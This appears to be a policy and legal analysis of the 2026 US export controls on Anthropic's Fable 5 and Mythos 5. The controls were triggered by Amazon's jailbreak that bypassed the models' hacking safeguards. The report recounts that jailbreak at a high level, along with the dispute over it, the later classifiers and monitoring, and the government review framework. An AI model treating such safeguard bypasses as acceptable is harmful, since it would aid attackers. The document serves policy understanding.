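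Administration officials describe a much worse workaround, one that would be close to a universal jailbreak. They say it opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If that is right, an attacker using Amazon's method could have got the same results from a cheaper product, or from an open-weight model that no American agency can recall.

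The company ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public after a recent private funding round valued it at $965 billion. But several government officials made a similar point, telling the New York Times that an Amazon document explaining the problem was misleading because OpenAI's top model had the same capabilities. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also examined the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

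Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, and she told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings. She said the model had helped with ordinary defensive work, and that defenders need AI for this work to keep up with attackers. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led an open letter from experts. According to SC Media, the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and said the bypass only allowed a kind of code review that should not count as an attack. They also complained that the directive had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

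Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be capable of similar things. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had likewise said that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and, eventually, universal ones, and that it planned to detect and stop them through monitoring.

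In reply to the comparison with weaker models, an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, Amazon's finding matters less than the fact that someone got past the safeguards within days, when Anthropic itself had said the model behind them was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. The breach would warrant investigation even if it had not yet caused harm.

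This is a reasonable worry, but Amazon's report is weak evidence for it. The report showed that people could get Fable 5 to do things that weaker models do freely. To show that people could also get at its more dangerous skills, the government needed an example of someone doing so. Davies's results in Britain come closer to that than anything Amazon is known to have found. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That statement is compatible with "substantial progress" toward one, but the progress makes it less reassuring.

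Anthropic had also encouraged officials' fears by saying publicly throughout the spring that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

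Emil Michael says Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model. Sacks goes further, saying the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" both. Sacks may not have heard the calls himself, since he had recently left as White House AI czar and said he based his account on conversations with many people inside and outside the administration.

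Unnamed officials support him. One told Axios on the first night that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company would not do anything at first and dismissed the problem as "not a real issue".

People close to Anthropic deny this. They say the company was happy to discuss the problem and never refused to fix it, but none of them says that Anthropic agreed to take the models down before the letter came. The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out, and the company has said publicly that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product that so many people use.

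Michael's version is better supported than Sacks's. Anthropic almost certainly declined to withdraw the models when officials first asked. Whether it also refused to repair them is disputed, and depends largely on what officials asked for. The administration says Anthropic could choose between fixing the model and withdrawing it, while Anthropic says officials simply told it to take the models down.

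Nobody could have fixed the problem in the time available that Friday afternoon, so "fix it or withdraw it" amounted to "withdraw it". Security experts told the Financial Times that repairing this sort of weakness would take weeks, and that new ones might still appear. Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but doing so and getting the controls lifted took until the end of June.

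Michael also leaves out how little Anthropic may have known when it declined. Anthropic's sources say the first call included a deadline but no details. The company said in a statement that evening that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. However, Amazon had already given Anthropic its findings, and Anthropic reviewed a report that night that it believed was behind the directive. Anthropic probably soon guessed what the complaint was about without knowing whether officials had anything more.

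A more cautious company might have taken Fable 5 offline for a weekend while it found out more. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access, "this would have never happened". The source was speaking in hindsight, but a pause would have harmed Anthropic far less than the shutdown did. On the other hand, a company that withdraws its main product after one unexplained phone call has more or less accepted that officials can recall any model by asking.

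### Does "within two hours" fit?

Michael said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing. The most firmly established time is the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm. If the controls began then, his account puts the refusal at 3:21 pm or later.

| Starting point | Time (Eastern) | Time until the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning, in most accounts | Thursday, June 11 | About a day |
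| First reported call to Anthropic | Friday, 1:15 pm | 4 hours 6 minutes |
| End of the 90 minutes | Friday, 2:45 pm | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Earliest refusal that would fit Michael's figure | Friday, 3:21 pm | 2 hours |

Michael's two hours cannot be counted from the first call, and counting from the missed deadline doesn't quite fit either. They would fit if he meant a refusal on a later call, after 3:21 pm. That is entirely possible because the calls continued through the afternoon, but no outlet has reported when the last refusal came. He may also have been rounding, or have confused the figure with the 90 minutes Anthropic had to comply. He was speaking from memory four months later, and the reports that name officials in touch with Anthropic that day mention Bessent and Lutnick, not Michael.

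Politico's account of a 24-hour effort also fits these times if the 24 hours began with Amazon's warning on Thursday. The other reports place the government's first contact with Anthropic on Friday, so officials probably spent much of those 24 hours talking to Amazon and to each other. An official told Axios that officials spent hours "early Friday" trying to persuade Anthropic, which conflicts with a first call at about 1 pm. One innocent explanation is that it was still mid-morning in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

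The 90 minutes is how long Anthropic had to obey an informal demand, while the two hours, if Michael is right, is how long the government took to turn a refusal into a legal order. The 90-minute figure is better supported, because several outlets heard it from people close to Anthropic or briefed on the talks, and the administration does not appear to have denied it. Michael is the only source for the two-hour figure. His broader point about urgency holds with either figure, because even four hours is extremely fast for a government that normally takes months to write an export rule.

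### Were there other reasons?

The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how it got access. The later reports about the South Korean company may explain the suspicion. If officials did have this worry, it would fit the concern about foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter better than Amazon's report does. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. If that is true, the company could hardly have addressed the concern.

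Officials also disagreed about what would end the episode. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough. If the first official was right, fully patching it on Friday afternoon would not have ended the episode.

Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute over military use of Claude, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these denials harder to believe the day after the letter, when he recalled on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". He was clearly pleased, but his post doesn't show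 that he had any part in the decision, and the White House had been working to repair relations with the company that spring. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the controls were a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's attitude counted against it. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business called the company's response to the problem "recklessness" and said the experience had damaged trust. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. Another source told Axios that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". These remarks support Michael's description of the June controls as a response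 to a company that would not cooperate. They fit less well with Lutnick's letter, which justified the controls by citing the risk from foreign spies.

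## What did it take to get the controls lifted, and how did other labs respond?

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. It let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 on June 26, two weeks after the directive, and dropped the licence requirement for both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against Amazon's method and promised to work more closely with the government. Meanwhile, OpenAI released its next model to about 20 companies first because officials asked it to.

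These weeks provide the best evidence on whether export controls change what AI companies do. The evidence is strong for Anthropic but weaker for the other labs, because several had agreed to government testing before June 12 and President Trump had already asked for it in an executive order.

### June 26: Mythos 5 returns to selected users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the letter meant Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick listed these institutions in an annex. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use the model again. Canadian companies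 outside the annex still had no access.

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under export controls. Fable 5 was for the public and depended on its safeguards, which Amazon had found a way to bypass. A bypass mattered much less for the other model, because Anthropic knew every user and the government had approved them. Commerce had also started sorting users by institution instead of nationality, so Anthropic could now check who was allowed access.

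Lutnick wrote in his letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong hands. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, says it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

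Commerce spokesman Benno Kass presented the speed as an achievement, telling Semafor that the department had protected both security and America's lead in AI "in just two weeks". *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues instead that the changeable approach is "not a win for security" and that its unpredictability confuses markets. Two weeks is quick for a government review, but it is hard to plan a business around a rule that the government imposes in an afternoon and partly lifts two weeks later, without publishing the rule or its reasons.

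### June 30: the remaining controls go

Commerce lifted the remaining controls 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Lutnick set out the terms in another letter, which Reuters saw. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.

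The promise about future models went further than the directive, which covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". If Anthropic concealed a serious misuse of its next model, for example, Commerce could cite Lutnick's letter when restricting that model. This is probably the most lasting thing the government gained, since the controls lasted less than three weeks.

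Lifting the licence requirement did not immediately restore previous access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back the wider group of American and foreign partners. This was largely a return to its earlier practice, since it had also sought officials' approval for new partners in the spring.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic described its new safeguards and promises in its June 30 post:

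- A new classifier blocks Amazon's method almost every time. In the few remaining cases, the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.
- Security researchers can report possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.
- A new team will monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
- Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners will draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.
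- Government testers will get "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help them. They can test the safeguards too.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It will also join a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
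- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Only the new classifier directly fixes what Amazon found. Anthropic says the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers are more likely to get answers to them from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the product somewhat worse for ordinary users in order to fix a problem it considered minor, since it maintains that Amazon's method exposed no unusual hacking ability.

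Anthropic says its promises to the government reflect both existing work and new proposals, and that it had spent nearly two years working with the government on testing models before release. It does not say which promises are new, but the words "expanded" and "scaling up" suggest that several are increases in what it already did. The promise to report jailbreaks quickly is the most relevant to June, when the White House heard about the bypass from Amazon's chief executive.

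The severity scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion, because even one of Anthropic's smallest models could reproduce the exploit.

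An agreed scale could therefore protect Anthropic from another shutdown as well as reassure officials. But it would not have settled the argument in June. Officials believed the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, in which case the bypass would have scored high on the first two questions. The two sides would still have needed a tester they both trusted.

### OpenAI's limited release

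OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 companies after two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

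The government approved the companies that were given first access to the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI chose them and passed on their names. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

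OpenAI complied, but wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

OpenAI publicly called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had told staff much the same, according to The Information. This suggests OpenAI thought refusing would delay the wide release further. The company did not say what it thought would happen if it refused, but Anthropic's two models were offline when OpenAI made the decision.

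Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what they were. If they included stronger safeguards, the government's intervention may have made the model safer, but they could instead have been changes to the launch plan.

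Altman was more positive about the process by then. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected OpenAI's next model to go through more smoothly.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch and did what they asked, but the public still waited 13 days for the model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. OpenAI fared much better than Anthropic because it kept about 20 early users and never had to withdraw a product people already relied on.

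A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. If so, the main reason for the restriction was the model's capability rather than the company's behavior. This fits poorly with Michael's description of export controls as a response to companies that will not cooperate. A company's attitude may still affect whether officials send a request or a legal order, however.

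### Executive Order 14409 and its review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the directive. It set up a voluntary government review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the review has several steps:

1. The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
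2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

If a lab plans to give a covered model to its first outside partners on October 31, officials could start testing it on October 1. The public release would come later, but the order has no rule for when. It also doesn't provide for a pass or fail result, or require developers to fix the problems testers find.

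Section 3 of the order specifies that the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, which would include Commerce's export powers. The June 12 directive therefore did not contradict the text of the order, even though it required a licence ten days after Trump had promised a voluntary system.

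The agencies had 60 days to work out the details of the review. GPT-5.6 went through testing before they finished, so its case doesn't show how the completed review works. In June and July, CAISI did the extra testing, the White House asked for a limited release, and the government approved the first users.

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with companies, including Nvidia. They did not plan to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside the process would not see the details.

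The order classifies the hacking tests, which is understandable because publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass. But the framework also covers less sensitive matters, such as how the government protects a company's secrets and who gets early access, and the order does not classify the framework. When asked why the White House would not release it, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

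Keeping the White House's AI review framework secret favours the companies that helped draft it, because a smaller developer may not know whether its next model will need a review or how to prepare for one. Stan (2026) wrote in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The White House had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

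### Has the review become a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare on October 13, 2026, Adam Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system." Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asks which models it covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

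Conner makes his fuller argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step creates such a system but argues that the steps together do, because the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company can release it. The companies know what happened to Anthropic, so they cannot treat a request from officials as truly voluntary.

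Conner especially worries about secret favouritism. For example, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or hold up a company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested go ahead. These are hypothetical cases, not accusations against the administration. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He mainly objects to a president having this power without public rules, courts or Congress to check it.

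When news outlets reported that OpenAI had permission to release GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the official also cited the June 2 order and described any testing or meetings with government experts as voluntary.

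This answer is reasonable for GPT-5.6, since officials had asked for a limited release and the order did not oblige OpenAI to agree. It is not reasonable for Fable 5, which Anthropic could not lawfully offer to foreigners without a licence. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. According to Axios' source, he had also wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6.

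The licensing label fits what happened in June and July, when both leading labs had a model that most people could not use until officials were satisfied. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee was already using the label on June 29, while most people were still waiting for GPT-5.6, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). It is less certain that the label fits the framework completed in August. To find out, we would need to know the framework's terms or see what happens to a lab that refuses a request and releases its model anyway.

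The summer's arrangement was in one respect harsher than an ordinary licensing system, where applicants usually know the criteria and can challenge a refusal. OpenAI was waiting for approval that the White House said did not exist, so it had no decision to appeal.

### What the directive changed

Some of the labs' cooperation came before the directive, so the directive could not have caused it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements for government testing by May 5 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). OpenAI had said by June 5 that it would comply with the executive order (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

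| What a lab did | Timing | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing | Before the order and the directive | Talks with the government in the spring |
| OpenAI agreed to comply with the June 2 order | Before the directive | The order |
| Anthropic blocked Amazon's method | After the directive | The directive |
| Anthropic made promises to Commerce about future models | After the directive | The directive, though some of the work was older |
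| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | After the directive, but its talks with officials began earlier | A government request, probably with the directive in mind |
| OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra | After the directive | Its own finding about the model's hacking abilities |

Anthropic's case is the clearest because Commerce linked lifting the controls to what the company had done. Anthropic might have patched the bypass anyway, as companies routinely do, but perhaps not within weeks if that meant more false alarms. The controls made the patch urgent because Fable 5 could earn nothing while it was offline.

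OpenAI's decision is harder to explain. Conner writes that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which seems right, but the company has not said publicly that this was why it agreed. It also had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute with the government. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed to go public, and investors would not welcome such a dispute over a company's newest product. The directive probably made OpenAI more willing to accept a restriction it disliked, but OpenAI may well have agreed without the directive.

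Labs also release models in stages for their own reasons. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public in April, when no law required it to. OpenAI later slowed GPT-6 Astra after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might reach "Critical", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at that level, given suitable tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely on its own.

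OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3. It planned to add paying customers within days and kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This resembles the plan for GPT-5.6, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI's own assessment. GPT-5.6 remains the clearest example of a lab delaying a release because the government asked.

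When Michael defended export controls in October, he still used Anthropic in June as his example. This suggests that he had no other case he could mention, but is-informed letters are private, so other labs may have received them too. The public learned about Anthropic's letter quickly because the company shut down a product that many people were using. A lab that received a letter before a launch could postpone the launch instead.

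## Is it legal to use export controls this way?

Some of the June directive was probably lawful, but its broadest part, the ban on foreign customers, probably was not. No court had ruled on the question by December 2026. The government has a good case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the models' weights, but a much weaker one for restricting customers who only typed questions into a website.

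Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the "mere usage" of a model. An unprecedented order can still be legal, but both sides have to argue from rules that officials designed for other purposes.

### Is it an export when a foreigner uses a model?

A customer in Paris and a French student in Boston both receive text from Fable 5 but not its weights or code, so neither case fits the legal definition of an export well.

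The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the same view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that giving someone remote access to software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule cited in the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

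The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. Commerce can argue that access amounts to release if it lets a rival rebuild much of the model. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code.

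That comparison is fair but not decisive, since distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, though, so the risk of it is a better reason to limit the heaviest users than to ban a student who wants help with an essay.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The government could reply that legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has, and that a bill only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means. But the bill and guidance going back 17 years together make Commerce's reading hard to defend.

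The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, by contrast, do cover some cloud-based services. They rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to many kinds of dealings with foreigners besides exports. The Harvard essay concludes that the government would have had an even weaker legal case for using that statute against Fable 5, partly because the act protects the exchange of "informational materials".

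### Could the answers themselves be exports?

The government may do better by arguing that a model's answers are exports. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel made this argument before the directive, in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They argue that export rules apply to information because of its content, regardless of who or what produced it. For example, a missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as it is in a leaked file.

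They also had some evidence. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on weapons-export rules, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. The rules were the State Department's, not Commerce's, but Commerce's definition of technology depends on content in the same way.

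Khawam and Schnabel think the company that runs a model is usually the exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Because civil penalties do not require intent, a company is not automatically excused when a user jailbreaks its model. Amazon's finding therefore has some legal weight. If the exploit code Fable 5 wrote counted as controlled technology, Anthropic could have broken export law by letting a foreign customer obtain the same code.

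Export rules exclude information that is already public, which would help Anthropic with the software weaknesses it described as previously known. But the exclusion does not cover everything a model produces, because a model can combine public facts into something new, and giving an answer to one person does not make it public.

But Commerce's letter did not make this argument. It named the two models rather than particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. Khawam and Schnabel do not recommend a blanket ban either. They call the existing rules "ill-suited" to AI because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and they want the government to focus on the most sensitive subjects. Rozenshtein thinks that fear of dangerous answers could justify a ban on all foreign access only if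 the model's filters are inadequate, and Anthropic and the government disagree about whether they are.

How the law treats a particular use therefore depends on what the foreigner receives:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at the lab works with the weights | Very probably, since the weights are the technology itself |
| A customer in Paris gets help with a cover letter | Probably not, since neither the model nor controlled information leaves the country |
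| A customer in Paris gets unpublished instructions for making a controlled item | Probably, because controlled information crosses the border |
| A French student in Boston uses the model through a website | Probably not, unless an answer contains controlled information |

### Do the two provisions fit a public model?

Even if access counts as an export, Commerce still needs a provision that lets it require a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a regulation about the military intelligence services of ten countries and a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

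In his letter, Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve, according to the Harvard essay. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that he did not mention cybersecurity either. Officials talked publicly about a jailbreak, while Lutnick cited foreign spies in the letter. The two reasons are compatible, since a spy could use the jailbreak, but a court might well ask which one the government had evidence for.

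S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers at that centre considered Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, because a model with strong safeguards may still be too dangerous to spread widely.

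The emerging-technology provision has an exception for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers, but this does not protect Anthropic. Under the U.S. Code, the exception means that the commerce secretary does not have to require a licence for such products, but he still may.

The protection for informational materials is more promising, although the Harvard essay describes it as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack. The emerging-technology provision forbids the secretary to control any technology described in section 1702(b), the part of the sanctions law that contains this protection. Commerce therefore could not rely on that provision if Fable 5 counts as informational material. Classifying the model that way seems a stretch, since people use it to write and run code. It is easier to argue that the model's answers qualify, and that argument overlaps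 with free speech rulings on computer code.

The regulations also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. But Anthropic gave the public access to Fable 5, not copies of it. The company would also find it awkward to argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it has already published the model to them.

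### Did Commerce skip a required step?

There is no public sign that Fable 5, which had been available for three days, went through the identification process and comment period that the emerging-technology provision requires.

Commerce's best answer is that identifying a field such as advanced AI should be enough, because interim controls would be of little use in an emergency if Commerce first had to invite comments on each new product. If that answer fails, Commerce can still turn to the military intelligence regulation.

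ECRA exempts Commerce from the general rules on public comment, but that exemption does not cover this comment period, which ECRA itself requires. When deciding how strict a control should be, the secretary must also consider which countries the United States already restricts and who might use the technology. An identical licence requirement for Canada and China shows little sign that the secretary considered either.

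If Commerce had relied only on the military intelligence regulation and limited the letter to the ten countries that regulation covers, Anthropic might have been able to obey without a global shutdown. Officials would also have had to accept ordinary checks on where Anthropic's customers were.

### Could a company win in court?

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. ECRA removes most of this protection. Section 4821, *Administrative procedure*, exempts export control work from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A judge therefore could not use the APA to overturn the June directive for being foolish or badly explained.

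Civil penalties are an exception, because the government can impose them only after offering a hearing. A company could get a hearing by defying the order and waiting for a fine, but the potential penalties make this far too risky for a service with millions of users.

A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts have long heard such claims even when a statute blocks ordinary review, but they generally require a clear violation rather than a doubtful interpretation. The remote access argument might fail this test, because ECRA's definition of an export includes transmission "in any manner" and leaves room for disagreement. The argument about the missing comment period is more likely to pass, because that requirement is explicit.

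Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on June 23. It is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the directive went beyond what ECRA allows. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

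Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again, so the court never ruled on the merits. Any short-lived control is hard to challenge because it can end before a court rules. Courts sometimes decide such cases anyway if the government is likely to act the same way again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, which would help a company argue that this is likely. But the company would have to be willing to go to court against a department with which it had just resolved a dispute.

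Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, partly because officials may have secret intelligence. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation show that this deference has limits. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. But a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

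Congress cannot remove the Constitution's guarantee of due process. That guarantee normally entitles a company to notice, reasons and a chance to respond before the government takes something valuable from it. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and, by its own account, no specific details. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Her firm's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's June 30 letter did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal before any new controls.

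The government can answer that an emergency allows it to act first and hear the company afterwards, as it does when it seizes contaminated food. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, and it negotiated with officials over the following weeks. The Supreme Court also held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. These are good answers for a control that lasts a few days, but they weaken the longer it continues. The June directive had no end date and applied until BIS revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

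### Did the government single out one company?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Commerce applied export controls selectively to a company the administration disliked. It notes that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no similar controls. Four House members raised the same issue in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asking whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard and planned to send letters to other developers.

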